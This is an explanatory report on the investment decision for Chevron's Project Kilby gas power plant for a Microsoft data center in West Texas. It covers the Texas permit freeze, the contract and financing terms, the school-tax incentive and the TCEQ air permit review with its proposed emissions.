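# Chevron's Investment Decision on the Project Kilby Data Center Power Plant and the Texas Permit Freeze

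## The October 2026 report and the project behind it

Project Kilby is a gas-fired power plant that the oil company Chevron and a smaller partner, Joulent, plan to build near Pecos in West Texas. It would supply about 2.67 gigawatts to a Microsoft data center next door. When Chevron signed the supply contract with Microsoft in June 2026, it said it expected to make its final investment decision, the formal commitment to fund construction, by the end of the year. On October 1, Tim McDonnell of the news site Semafor reported that the decision could slip into 2027 and attributed the possible delay to Texas politics.

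The politics consisted mainly of a September order from Governor Greg Abbott, which told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data center projects until the state's grid and water agencies had finished audits. A pause he had announced in August stopped only new connections to the public grid, which Kilby does not need to start up. The September order applies to Kilby because it also covers projects that make their own power, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision*, where she summarized McDonnell's article for the technology site The Next Web.

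### What the executives told Semafor

Two named executives spoke to McDonnell. Daniel Droog, Chevron's vice president for power solutions, came closest to supporting the headline when he said, "Permitting and regulatory side has caused some slowdown or potential delay." According to Stan, he was referring to AI projects across Texas. He was more optimistic about Kilby itself, which he said was still on track to produce power by 2028.

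Michael Wortley, the new chief financial officer of Joulent, said the contracts were days or a couple of weeks from being signed and that he expected the project to get its permits. Both statements are paraphrased, so it is hard to judge exactly how confident he was. Early earthworks had already begun.

Neither man is on record as saying that the decision would move to 2027, and Stan's account does not attribute that date to any executive. McDonnell may have heard it from someone at one of the companies, or he may have inferred it because Chevron is unlikely to commit without permits, the state had stopped issuing them, and three months of the year remained. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a Chevron executive saying that the company was postponing Kilby because of the governor, and nobody at Chevron is quoted as saying so.

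Wortley's remark about contracts complicates the headline a little. The construction contracts were unsigned on October 1, and an order to stop issuing permits does not forbid two companies to sign a contract. This work was already unfinished on July 31, before either of Abbott's pauses. That day Jeff Gustavson, who runs Chevron's New Energies business, told investors that permitting and "EPC activities" (engineering, procurement and construction) were still "progressing towards" a decision later in the year, according to Chevron's *2026 2Q Earnings Conference Call Edited Transcript* (2026). So when McDonnell wrote, the project lacked at least a permit and signed construction contracts, and the state controlled only the permit. The two may be connected, though, because a builder asked to fix a price and a start date will want to know when the permit is coming.

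Chevron had also left itself room to delay. In its June announcement, Chevron (2026) made the year-end date "subject to the completion of other necessary conditions", and the legal notice underneath disclaimed any duty to update such forecasts unless the law requires it. The company could therefore miss the date without announcing it. It had already missed an earlier target. Bloomberg Law's *Chevron Picks Texas for First AI Data Center Power Project* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the company expected to decide early in 2026 and to have the plant running in 2027. The schedule had slipped by most of a year before Abbott's pause.

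### The plant, the site and the parties

Reeves County, where the plant would stand, has about 4,000 households spread over 2,600 square miles, according to *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (Blum, 2026). It lies in the Permian Basin, the largest oil and gas region in the United States, where only ExxonMobil produces more than Chevron. Gas is abundant there and local demand for electricity is small, so Chevron sought to bring a very large customer to the gas. The project is named after Jack Kilby, the Texas Instruments engineer who invented the integrated circuit.

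News coverage tends to express the plant's capacity as a number of homes, but the conversion rates differ. Blum writes that Kilby would produce enough power for more than 2 million homes. *Chevron to build massive gas plant for Texas data centers* (Webb, 2025) reported a first plan for at least 2.5 gigawatts, expandable to 5, and estimated that 5 gigawatts would serve 1.25 million homes. Blum's figure implies about 1.3 kilowatts per home, roughly an average American household's draw over a year. Webb's implies 4 kilowatts, which is closer to household demand on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning on. Kilby would not serve any homes, at least at first, so its capacity of 2.67 gigawatts is the more useful figure.

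Most of that capacity would come from large turbines made by GE Vernova. The rest would come from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary that makes gas turbines. RBN Energy (2026) described a July presentation in which Chevron planned to power the site initially with 12 smaller turbines, add seven larger ones later, and connect to the state grid in 2030–31. Blum likewise describes a start in 2028 and a build-up through 2031.

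Given this order of work, Droog's assurance of "power by 2028" applies to the opening stage, which Chevron could reach with only a small part of the plant running. It gives little indication of when the large turbines would arrive on site or when Microsoft would have the full 2.67 gigawatts.

Sources disagree on how many large turbines the plant will have. RBN Energy gives seven and Blum "at least seven", but California Insider, drawing on the project's application for a state tax break, reported that Chevron had ordered seven and meant only five for West Texas. The state comptroller recommended approving that application in January 2026, five months before the Microsoft contract. The plan most likely changed in between, so seven is the better number for the current design.

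Several companies have a part in the project:

| Party | Part in Project Kilby |
|---|---|
| Chevron | Supplies gas and land; makes the final investment decision |
| Energy Forge One | Chevron's wholly owned subsidiary; signed the Microsoft contract and applied for the state tax break |
| Joulent | Develops the plant in partnership with Chevron |
| Texas Pacific Land | Provides additional land and water services |
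| Microsoft | Buys the electricity for 20 years and operates the data center |

Joulent is the power-development arm of Engine No. 1, an energy investment firm, the news service Argus reported in a June interview with Brian Boland, who then held Wortley's current finance post. Blum calls Chevron and Joulent's arrangement a joint venture. In its announcement, Chevron says only that it and Engine No. 1 "have been collaborating on the development", and gives no ownership shares. Since Chevron owns all of Energy Forge One, Joulent's stake must be in another entity or come at a later stage. Chevron also refers to "Chevron's Final Investment Decision", which confirms that the decision the market is waiting for is Chevron's.

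Two features of the design are relevant to the permits. Chevron plans to use brackish groundwater, which is too salty to drink, instead of fresh water. It also plans to install selective catalytic reduction, a system that injects ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, turning nitrogen oxides (a cause of smog) into nitrogen and water vapor.

### Why the plant would start without the grid

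On-site power is electricity generated beside the user and delivered without passing through the public network. The industry calls this "behind the meter" because the power never crosses the utility's meter. Many factories and refineries have long made some of their own electricity, usually with a grid connection as backup. Kilby is unusual in its size and in doing without that backup for its first years. On the day Chevron announced the contract, Lee (2026) reported in *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* that the plant would initially have no grid connection.

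Speed is the main reason to build off the grid. Gustavson told investors in July that the grid could not keep up with demand from the largest technology companies and that he expected the shortage to last for years. A developer that brings its own turbines can avoid waiting for new transmission lines and the grid operator's studies. It can also tell the public that its customer is not competing with households for power, which Gustavson told Blum officials in Austin had asked for. He added that Kilby could join the grid once the grid had caught up, but that there was no urgency, although his company's slides give a date of 2030–31.

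When a generator on the grid fails, hundreds of others make up the loss within seconds. A plant that runs off the grid needs its own spare capacity, or its customer has to cut consumption when one of its generators fails. It also needs all of its equipment early, and Boland told Argus that buying turbines and high-voltage gear ahead of time had been "critical" to winning the Microsoft deal.

By staying off the grid, the project avoided needing approval for a connection but became more exposed to state permitting, because burning gas on site produces emissions that require a permit. In August, the arrangement had also looked like political protection. Blum wrote that month that Chevron and Microsoft could go ahead despite Abbott's pause on grid connections because they were not asking for one.

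### What a final investment decision changes

A company developing a large plant spends money in stages. Early on it pays for engineering studies, land, permit applications and lawyers, and, if equipment is scarce, deposits to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue. These sums can be large and still be a small share of the total, and the company can cancel the project by writing them off or, in the case of turbines, by selling them or using them elsewhere. That stage ends with the final investment decision, when the company's leadership approves the full budget and the company tells the builder to proceed with the whole job. From then on, most of the money goes out on a fixed schedule, and cancelling means paying penalties to contractors and suppliers.

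No general rule caps what a company may spend beforehand, so the amount depends on its board and its appetite for risk. Chevron has already spent a good deal. Gustavson said in August that the company had reserved equipment a year and a half earlier, which puts the reservation in early 2025, well before it had a signed customer. Construction had not started on June 22, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chevron strikes agreement with Microsoft to power Texas data center* (2026), but earthworks had started by October.

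None of this is the investment decision, though a reader following the news could easily mistake it for one. Moving earth costs little compared with installing turbines. Even a signed construction contract may not mean the decision has been made, since owners often sign contracts that let the builder begin limited work but require the owner's notice before the rest can start. The exact amount of money that depends on that notice is not public. Fortune (2026) called the project "multibillion-dollar" in April, when Chevron and Microsoft were still in exclusive talks.

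### The state bodies involved

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues the state's air and water permits. A gas plant of Kilby's size needs a TCEQ air permit before the turbines go up, whether or not its electricity reaches the public grid. The governor appoints the three commissioners who run the agency.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is a nonprofit company that operates the power grid covering most of the state. It continuously balances supply and demand and studies requests from large new users to connect. Kilby would need ERCOT's approval for the grid connection planned for 2030–31, but not to begin supplying Microsoft.

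The Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees ERCOT and writes the rules of the electricity market, including the terms for connecting large users to the grid. The governor also appoints its members. The Houston business site EnergyCapital HTX reported that, before the August pause, Abbott had given the commission and ERCOT until July 17 to address his recommendations on data centers, including annual reports on electricity and water use.

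The governor influences air permits and grid connections through the people he appoints and the instructions he gives their agencies, though he does not approve either himself. Abbott used that influence openly in 2026. When President Trump called the August pause an economic mistake, Abbott defended it on grounds of grid capacity and water, according to *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause* (Jones, 2026). The following month he went further and turned to TCEQ, the only one of the three agencies whose approval Kilby needed before it could start.

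## What must be agreed before Chevron commits: customer, equipment, construction and taxes

Besides the air permit, Chevron needs a customer, turbines, a builder with a firm price, a way to pay for the plant and a settled tax bill before its leadership can judge whether the project is worth the money. By the end of July 2026, before either of Abbott's pauses, it had the customer, the turbine order and the tax agreement. It did not yet have the construction contracts, and it had described its financing only in general terms.

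### The turbines

Chevron ordered the most expensive machines in the plant before it had a buyer for the electricity, whereas a cautious developer would have found the buyer first. By November 2025, its partnership with Engine No. 1 had secured an order for seven large GE Vernova turbines, as Crowley reported in *Chevron selects West Texas for first AI data center power project* (2025), but Chevron was still negotiating with a customer it would not name.

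Gustavson's remarks suggest two different dates for the turbine order. Wiseman (2026), in *Chevron Signs Behind-the-Meter Power Pact with Microsoft*, reports that he told a J.P. Morgan conference on June 23, 2026, that Chevron had "really leaned into that commitment two years ago". Wiseman took this to mean the turbine order, which would put it in mid-2024. Gustavson's August remark to Blum implies early 2025, which fits better with the partnership that Chevron and Engine No. 1 announced in January 2025.

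The hurry was due to the long queue for turbines. GE Vernova's contracted gas-turbine capacity grew from 83 to 100 gigawatts in one quarter, according to lanin's Substack newsletter, *What Microsoft and Chevron Left Out of the Pecos Headlines*. A developer that waited until June 2026 to order would have been behind all those buyers and could hardly have promised power in 2028. The shortage would also make the turbines easier to sell if Chevron dropped Kilby.

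The output of the seven machines is less certain. The newsletter identifies them as GE Vernova's 7HA model, which comes in versions of 290, 384 and 430 megawatts. If Chevron ordered the middle version, the seven would produce 2.69 gigawatts, almost exactly what Microsoft has contracted for. The smaller Solar Turbines units would then provide some spare capacity, which the plant would need because it would have no grid to fall back on. Industrial Info Resources, the market-research firm that published Wiseman's article, lists a smaller plant, with 1.58 gigawatts at first and 987 megawatts added later. That total is about 100 megawatts short of the contract.

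### The Microsoft contract

Securing a customer before the investment decision matters more for Kilby than for most power plants. A plant on the Texas grid can sell into the wholesale market if its main buyer withdraws. Kilby could not do that until its planned grid connection in 2030–31, so Microsoft would be its only source of income for its first years. Several other large Texas projects have stalled at this step. In August, Blum named three that had no customer yet: Fermi's Project Matador, Pacifico Energy's GW Ranch and Energy Abundance's Data City.

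Chevron and Microsoft reached their agreement in two steps. On April 1, 2026, they and Engine No. 1 announced an exclusivity agreement, which commits the parties to negotiate only with each other for a time but does not oblige anyone to buy or build anything. In a statement quoted in *Microsoft and Chevron enter exclusivity deal* (Blum, 2026), the three companies said, "No commercial terms have been finalized". Blum also reported that Chevron had spent months negotiating with potential customers among the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest cloud data centers. In November, however, Crowley had described the talks as already exclusive, with one unnamed buyer. The public accounts do not show whether that buyer was Microsoft and the April announcement formalized an existing arrangement, or whether an earlier negotiation fell through.

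The binding contract, a 20-year power purchase agreement, followed on June 22, and Gustavson gave investors its main terms in July. It covers 2.67 gigawatts of "firm" capacity, which the plant must be able to supply at any hour. The contract is also "take-or-pay", meaning Microsoft pays for the agreed amount even if it uses less. Microsoft therefore bears most of the cost if it fills the data center more slowly than planned or if demand for AI computing falls.

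Microsoft is buying about a third more capacity than its Pecos campus seems to need. It described the site as roughly 2 gigawatts, to be built over five to seven years. Spare generators would explain part of the difference, and cooling and other equipment might explain more if the 2 gigawatts covers only the computers.

Neither the price nor the clauses that matter most for the timing of the decision are public. Those clauses would set what Chevron owes Microsoft if power arrives late, and would let either company leave if Chevron has not committed by a certain date. Long power contracts often contain both. If this one does, Chevron may have a private deadline firmer than the one it has given investors.

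### How the target dates moved

| Date of statement | Investment decision | First power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12, 2025 | Early 2026 | 2027 | Crowley |
| April 1, 2026 | – | Late 2027 at the earliest | Blum |
| June 22, 2026 | By the end of 2026 | 2028 | Chevron; lanin |
| July 31, 2026 | Later in 2026 | – | Chevron |
| August 8, 2026 | – | 2028, building up through 2031 | Blum |
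| October 1, 2026 | Possibly 2027 | 2028 | Semafor |

Between November and June, the expected date of Chevron's investment decision slipped by most of a year and first power by about a year. Because both dates slipped by similar amounts, Chevron seems to have pushed back the whole schedule because of a late start rather than a longer construction time.

Chevron does not appear to have given a public reason for this first delay. The most likely reason is that it had no committed customer. The companies announced after the first quarter of 2026 had ended that they had no commercial terms, so Chevron could not have decided "early" in the year unless it was willing to build without that commitment. Chevron signed the customer in June and set a new decision date at the same time.

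Permitting may have contributed to the first delay. Energy Forge One had applied for its air permit by October 2025, and in June Chevron still expected to wait for permitting to finish before deciding. But that was the ordinary process, months before Abbott ordered the freeze. The first delay therefore weakens the case for blaming a second on politics alone. Kilby is Chevron's first power plant for a data center, and the company had already been too optimistic once about how quickly it could put the project together.

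### The construction contracts

An engineering, procurement and construction contractor designs and builds the plant and buys most of the remaining equipment. Until the owner has a contract with that firm, it has only an estimate of the plant's cost, and a large error could wipe out much of the expected profit. Companies therefore usually negotiate the contract in full before making the investment decision.

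This was the largest commercial issue still unsettled for Kilby in the summer, and it is unclear whether the companies ever signed, as Joulent's finance chief expected them to in October. If they signed that month, the permit was the main remaining obstacle, and the case that the state was holding up the decision is fairly strong. If they were still negotiating in November, Chevron could not have made a normal investment decision even with a permit.

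### What the plant would cost and earn

The usual cost figure for Kilby is about $7 billion. It comes from people familiar with the deal, according to lanin, and was already circulating in April, before Microsoft signed. Chevron has not confirmed it.

The closest figure to a company estimate is the $6.503 billion capital investment listed for Energy Forge One in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology, and Innovation (JETI)* (2026), a list of projects in the state's school-tax program. Energy Forge One applied in November 2025, when Chevron was planning a plant of about 2.5 gigawatts, so the figure may be slightly out of date, but it suggests that $7 billion is about right. At $7 billion, the contracted 2.67 gigawatts would cost roughly $2,600 per kilowatt.

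Chevron expects "mid-teens returns", which means that investors would earn something like 15 percent a year on the money they put in. A simplified calculation gives an idea of what the contract has to bring in. Suppose that the owners spend the whole $7 billion at the start, want 15 percent a year for 20 years, and have a worthless plant at the end. The yearly income they need, after fuel, running costs and taxes, is

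$7 billion × 0.15 ÷ (1 − 1.15⁻²⁰) ≈ $1.1 billion.

At full output, a 2.67-gigawatt plant would produce about 23 million megawatt-hours a year. Microsoft would then pay about $48 per megawatt-hour towards the cost of building the plant, plus fuel and operating costs. The real contract will differ, since Chevron would build in stages and the plant would still have value after 20 years.

Gustavson also told investors that the income would be "independent of commodity price cycles". This is a large part of the attraction for Chevron, whose profits rise and fall with the price of oil. Microsoft would owe the same payments whatever the oil price.

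The claim is safer for the plant's revenue than for its profit, because gas is the plant's main running cost. Gas is very cheap in this part of Texas because oil wells in the Permian produce it as a by-product and the pipelines cannot carry all of it away. Producers have at times paid other companies to take it. According to lanin, the price at the Waha hub, the local trading point, had closed below zero at least 87 times in 2026 by late June and averaged about minus $5.66 per million British thermal units in April.

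The newsletter estimates that Kilby would burn about 0.6 billion cubic feet of gas a day at full output. Crowley put Chevron's own daily gas output at 3 billion, so the plant could use as much as a fifth of it. A nearby customer that buys gas for 20 years is worth a good deal to Chevron, perhaps more than the return on the power plant alone would indicate.

Cheap gas may not last. One pipeline expansion out of the Permian opened in June 2026, and the developer of a larger line expected to finish it late in the year. If the local price recovers, the effect on Chevron depends on who bears the fuel cost. If Microsoft pays the market price for gas on top of a fixed charge for the plant, Chevron's margin on electricity hardly changes. If Chevron has promised electricity at a fixed price with fuel included, it benefits from cheap gas now but later forgoes selling that gas elsewhere at a higher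 price. The price terms are private, so outsiders cannot tell how independent the project is of commodity prices.

### Who would pay for it

The Microsoft contract also makes it easier to borrow. Gustavson said in June that a 20-year agreement would let Chevron use project finance "to minimize the capital commitment we're making in this". In project finance, lenders lend to a company that owns only the plant and rely on the plant's income for repayment. If the project fails, they generally have little or no claim on the parent company's other assets.

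Borrowing can have a large effect on returns. If lenders supplied 60 percent of a $7 billion plant at 6 percent interest over 20 years (assumed figures, since Chevron has published none), about $800 million a year would repay the loan and give the owners a 15 percent return on their own $2.8 billion. Without the loan, the owners would need $1.1 billion a year for the same return. Chevron has not said whether its mid-teens target is before or after borrowing, and a mid-teens return after borrowing would be much less impressive.

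Lenders who can be repaid only from the plant tend to insist on the sales contract, a dependable construction price and the permits before they release money. A missing air permit could therefore delay the loans even if Chevron were willing to take the risk.

Chevron does not need the loans to build Kilby, because it could start with its own cash and refinance later. It earned $9.92 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times its profit a year earlier, as Mishra reported in *Chevron reports net income of $9.9bn in Q3 2026* (2026), and it had cut its debt by more than $8 billion in the previous quarter. A shortage of money probably wouldn't explain any delay, but a preference for using other people's money could be part of the reason.

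Chevron's partner, Engine No. 1, may provide some of that money. It has an option to take half of the project and contribute a matching share of the capital, according to Bloomberg reporting that lanin cites. Joulent would then become an owner later, if Engine No. 1 uses the option. If the plant costs $7 billion, Chevron's half would be $3.5 billion before any borrowing, spread over several years. That is less than a fifth of what Chevron plans to invest in 2026 alone.

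Eimear Bonner, Chevron's chief financial officer, said on the July call that the company's long-term spending plans included Kilby in both its own capital budget, which runs from $18 billion to $21 billion a year, and its separate outlook for affiliates, the companies it partly owns. This is consistent with shared ownership. Whether Engine No. 1 has decided to use its option is not public. Chevron would want to know before it commits, because the answer could double its share of the bill.

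### The school-tax agreement

Property tax is a large yearly cost for a plant worth billions of dollars, so a developer tries to settle the amount before calculating the plant's return. Texas offers some large projects a discount through the Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI), which the legislature passed in 2023 to replace an older program, Chapter 313.

JETI reduces the tax that pays for a school district's daily operations, such as teachers' salaries. For ten years, the district taxes the project on only half its value, according to *State Incentive*, a guide from the economic development corporation of Forney, Texas. The state then uses its general revenue to make up the district's loss, as Community Impact explained in *Aviation semiconductor manufacturers apply for Texas property tax breaks* (2024). The schools in Pecos should therefore lose little or nothing, and taxpayers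 across Texas carry the cost.

The reported $227 million matches the governor's list dated April 30, 2026, where Energy Forge One's incentive is $227,827,401, the largest of any project. The ten projects with signed agreements at that date had incentives worth $288 million in total, the largest being $147 million for a drug factory that Eli Lilly plans in Houston. Kilby is listed as creating 25 jobs. JETI requires most projects to create a minimum number of jobs but exempts power plants that can run on demand.

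The program excludes data centers. Lanin argues that Kilby gets around this rule, since a power plant that serves only a data center receives a benefit that the data center could not. The argument has some force because Texas waived the job requirement for new power plants, presumably because the grid is short of supply, and Kilby would add nothing to the grid for its first years. But the law covers electricity generation in general, and Energy Forge One did not have to misrepresent the plant to qualify.

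The application has succeeded. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Application Details* shows the following sequence, apart from the school board's vote, which comes from CivicIQ's *District Approves Energy Forge One Tax Incentive* (2026):

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 10, 2025 | Comptroller posts Energy Forge One's application |
| December 2025 | Comptroller posts three supplements to it |
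| February 11, 2026 | Comptroller posts the recommendation to approve |
| February 17, 2026 | School district approves the application |
| July 24, 2026 | Comptroller posts the agreement |

The comptroller's list of *Current Agreements* now includes Energy Forge One, so January 29, 2027 is no longer a possible deadline. The comptroller's recommendation would have expired that day if the parties had not reached an agreement.

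One of those parties was the governor, since a JETI agreement is between the governor, the school district and the applicant, according to the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI) Applications* page. Abbott's side had therefore agreed to a tax break for Kilby by July 24, about two weeks before he halted new grid connections for data centers and less than ten weeks before his order to TCEQ affected Kilby as well. This makes it unlikely that he meant the order for this plant in particular. But the agreement deals only with tax, so it gives Chevron no claim to a permit.

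The money helps Chevron but is too small to determine whether it invests. It comes to about $23 million a year, or 2 percent of the $1.1 billion the plant would need to earn annually in the calculation that assumes no loans.

### Chevron's latest guidance

On December 2, 2026, Chevron announced that it would invest between $18.5 billion and $19.5 billion in 2027, about 3 percent more than in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Chevron Targets Up to $19.5 Billion in Organic Capital Spending for 2027* (2026). In *شيفرون ترفع إنفاقها الرأسمالي إلى 19 مليار دولار في 2027* (2026), the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah listed the Kilby power project in West Texas among the reasons for the increase, along with higher oil output in Venezuela and a petrochemicals expansion. It also reported that investment through affiliates would rise by 73 percent, to about $2.6 billion.

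The budget sets money aside but is not the investment decision. Bonner had already said in July that Kilby was in the company's spending plans, when Gustavson was telling the same investors that the decision was still to come. The budget suggests that Chevron expects to be spending on the plant in 2027 and has not shelved it, which would be consistent with a decision in either the last weeks of December or the spring.

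Chevron had apparently not announced a final investment decision by December 6. The last target date that clearly came from the company was "later this year," which Gustavson gave on July 31.

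## Getting the air permit: the steps and where the application stands

Energy Forge One applied for Kilby's air permit on October 17, 2025, and the three TCEQ commissioners plan to consider the application in Austin on December 16, 2026. If they issue the permit that day, Chevron will have about two weeks to make its investment decision before the end of the year.

The application covers three permits, which TCEQ reviews together. Permit 181895 is the state air quality permit. PSDTX1684 is a federal prevention of significant deterioration (PSD) permit, which large new polluters need in places where the air is clean. GHGPSDTX260 is the equivalent for greenhouse gases.

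### Fourteen months of review

TCEQ staff took a week to confirm that the paperwork was complete. They issued the first public notice, the *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit*, on October 24. They also put the application on an expedited track, for which companies pay a surcharge.

Next, in the technical review, the agency's staff check the applicant's emission estimates, pollution controls and computer modelling. If they are satisfied, the executive director, who heads the staff, drafts a permit and announces a preliminary decision to approve it. A second public notice then opens the draft to comment.

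Kilby had reached that stage by early June 2026. Ecoportal's *Texas avanza con los permisos para la nueva central eléctrica* (2026) reported that the application had passed its preliminary technical review and that TCEQ had responded favorably on June 5. The article is not very reliable, since it puts the plant's cost at $6.5 million, a thousandth of the figure in the state's tax records. But the agency's calendar supports the timing, since TCEQ's *Public Meeting* entry lists the meeting for 7 p.m. on June 10. Ecoportal places it at the Reeves County Civic Center in Pecos. TCEQ can announce a draft permit and a meeting in one document, as it did for Fermi's power plant in its *Combined Notice of Public Meeting and Notice of Application and Preliminary Decision* (2025).

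After the meeting, the staff had to answer the public's comments in writing. Once the agency mails those answers, people have 30 days to ask for a hearing, and it sends any requests to the commissioners only after that period ends. Kilby was on the December agenda by November 20, the date of Newsroom America's *TCEQ to Weigh Guadalupe River Permit Settlement, New Power Plant* (2026), so TCEQ probably mailed its answers by about October 21.

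Another air permit case suggests a similar date. Comments in that case closed on June 12, 2025, and TCEQ mailed its answers 111 days later, according to the TCEQ Office of Public Interest Counsel's *Response to Hearing Request*. The same interval after Kilby's public meeting would end on September 29. So the staff seem either to have finished their answers around the time of Abbott's September order or to have kept working on the file while the order stopped approvals. TCEQ resumed data center permitting on November 16, according to Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026), and Foxhall (2026) reported the change the next day in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*.

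| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 17, 2025 | Energy Forge One files the application |
| October 24, 2025 | TCEQ issues the first notice |
| By early June 2026 | Staff complete the draft permit and preliminary decision |
| June 10, 2026 | Public meeting in Pecos |
| Probably by October 21, 2026 | TCEQ mails its response to comments |
| November 16, 2026 | TCEQ resumes data center permitting |
| December 16, 2026 | Scheduled commission meeting |

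The federal Clean Air Act gives an agency one year to rule on a complete PSD application. If Kilby's application was complete in October 2025, the deadline passed during the freeze. Agencies often miss this deadline. When they do, the applicant does not automatically get a permit and can only ask a court to order a decision.

### Why the plant needs a federal permit

The PSD program applies where the air already meets national standards. Without it, new industry could pollute clean air up to the legal limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the program's minimum rules, and TCEQ issues the permits in Texas.

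In most industries, a new plant needs a PSD permit if it could emit 250 tons a year of any one of the main pollutants. The threshold is 100 tons for certain types of plant named in the law, including large steam-electric plants that burn fossil fuel. TCEQ's staff applied the lower threshold to another new Texas plant in a *Preliminary Determination Summary*. It should apply to Kilby too, because two of Kilby's units are "combined cycle", meaning that they would use the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam and drive a second turbine. Kilby would exceed either threshold, since its proposed nitrogen oxide emissions alone are 886 tons a year.

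Once one pollutant crosses the main threshold, much lower thresholds apply to the others, including 40 tons a year for sulfur dioxide and 7 for sulfuric acid mist. Kilby's emissions would far exceed both.

The applicant then has to prove two main things. The first is that the plant would use the "best available control technology" for each pollutant over its threshold. The agency decides case by case what that means, looking for the largest reduction achievable after considering cost, energy use and side effects. An applicant can reject a cleaner option as too expensive, but must justify this with figures.

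The company must also show that the air around the plant would stay within legal limits. It models how the exhaust would spread under past weather conditions and, where the effect is large enough to matter, adds pollution from other sources nearby. The total must stay below the national health standards. The increase must also fit within a fixed allowance for each area, so a plant can fail even where the air would still meet the health standards. The company must also examine effects on soil, vegetation and visibility, with stricter protection for large national parks. The nearest of those, Carlsbad Caverns and Guadalupe Mountains, are roughly 90 to 100 miles from the site.

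The greenhouse gas permit involves only some of these steps. Under a 2014 Supreme Court ruling, greenhouse gas emissions alone do not make a plant need a PSD permit. A plant that needs one for other pollutants must also use the best available controls for greenhouse gases if it would emit at least 75,000 tons of them a year. Kilby would emit about 150 times that. There is no national air standard for carbon dioxide, so the company has no limit to model against. For gas plants, agencies have usually accepted efficient turbines as the best available control and not required carbon capture, so this permit is unlikely to force Chevron to redesign the plant.

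### What Kilby would emit

Energy Forge One's proposed totals appear in TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*:

| Pollutant | Proposed tons per year |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 886 |
| Carbon monoxide | 692 |
| Ammonia | 684 |
| Fine particles | 605 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 269 |
| Sulfuric acid mist | 195 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 177 |
| Hazardous air pollutants | 139 |
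| Greenhouse gases, as CO2-equivalent | 11,564,705 |

The ammonia is largely a side effect of controlling nitrogen oxides. The plant injects ammonia for selective catalytic reduction, and some of it passes through the catalyst unreacted and leaves through the stack. A second catalyst would turn carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and destroy some of the organic compounds. Without these controls, the nitrogen oxide and carbon monoxide figures would be several times higher.

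The reported 11.5 million tons of CO2-equivalent is correct, though 11.6 million would be the closer rounding. CO2-equivalent converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century. The application lists 11,548,876 tons of carbon dioxide, 317 tons of methane and 22 tons of nitrous oxide. With the EPA's current conversion factors of 28 for methane and 265 for nitrous oxide, the calculation is

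11,548,876 + (317 × 28) + (21.7 × 265) ≈ 11,563,500 tons.

This is about 1,200 tons, or 0.01 percent, below the application's total. The difference is probably sulfur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in high-voltage switchgear that traps over 20,000 times as much heat as carbon dioxide. Leaks of about 100 pounds a year would account for it. These figures are in American short tons, and the total is about 10.5 million metric tons.

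The figure also fits the size of the plant. To release that much carbon dioxide, the plant would have to burn about 0.52 billion cubic feet of gas a day, a little under lanin's estimate of 0.6 billion at full output.

For comparison, nine gas plants planned for Texas data centers could together emit more than 130 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight. Floodlight equated that with the emissions of 35 coal-fired power plants. By the same conversion, Kilby would emit as much as about three. Plants usually emit less than their permits allow, because a permit has to cover the plant's heaviest use. Kilby may come closer to its limit than most, since a data center draws power day and night.

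### Which turbines the permit would cover

A Texas air permit specifies the equipment it covers. According to TCEQ's file, the draft permit for SL Energy, another large gas plant, authorizes two combustion turbines and names the Siemens model. A company that wants to add turbines later generally has to apply for an amendment.

The count matters here because Kilby's permit file does not match the usual description of the plant. Global Energy Monitor's *Kilby power plant* page, which draws on the application and the second notice, gives this list:

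| Units | Type | Capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Combined cycle | 1,111 |
| 3 | Large simple cycle | 990 |
| 12 | Solar Turbines, larger model | 373 |
| 29 | Solar Turbines, smaller model | 393 |
| **46** | | **2,868** |

The capacity of the combined-cycle units suggests that each has one large gas turbine, which would make five in all. That matches the tax application and weakens the case for the usual figure of seven, which may mistakenly include the two steam turbines. If Chevron does plan to install seven large gas turbines, it may need another round of permitting for the last two, but that would not prevent it from starting the plant.

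Global Energy Monitor cites only the second notice for the 41 smaller turbines, which suggests that the design may have changed during the review. The emissions in the October application may therefore differ from the limits in the draft permit. TCEQ warned in its summary that such figures can change before a decision.

### Who can object, and to what

News coverage has not named anyone who objected to Kilby's permit. Ecoportal mentions organized opposition to data centers in Amarillo and San Marcos, involving the Sierra Club, but both cities are hundreds of miles from Pecos. The June meeting is weak evidence of local concern because TCEQ holds one if its staff find significant public interest, but also if an interested person or a local legislator requests one.

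The December agenda is better evidence. Kilby's appearance on it makes it likely that at least one person or group has challenged the application, though Newsroom America's summary of the agenda mentions no challenger. TCEQ's executive director can normally issue an uncontested air permit without a vote of the commissioners. An application usually goes to them because somebody has asked for a contested case hearing, a trial-like proceeding before a judge, or has asked them to reconsider the staff's decision. In the SL Energy case, which involved such requests, the staff explained in TCEQ's *Executive Director's Response Hearing Requests and Requests for Reconsideration* that the commissioners had to consider the application at a public meeting before any final action.

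Getting a hearing is much harder than filing a comment. The person requesting one must be "affected", meaning they have a legal right or economic interest at stake in a way that the general public does not. In its first notice for Kilby, TCEQ told anyone requesting a hearing to give the location of their property, its distance from the plant and how they use it. A group needs at least one member who would qualify alone. The commissioners weigh distance and the likely effect on the person's health, property and use of natural resources, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that monitors TCEQ and often criticizes it.

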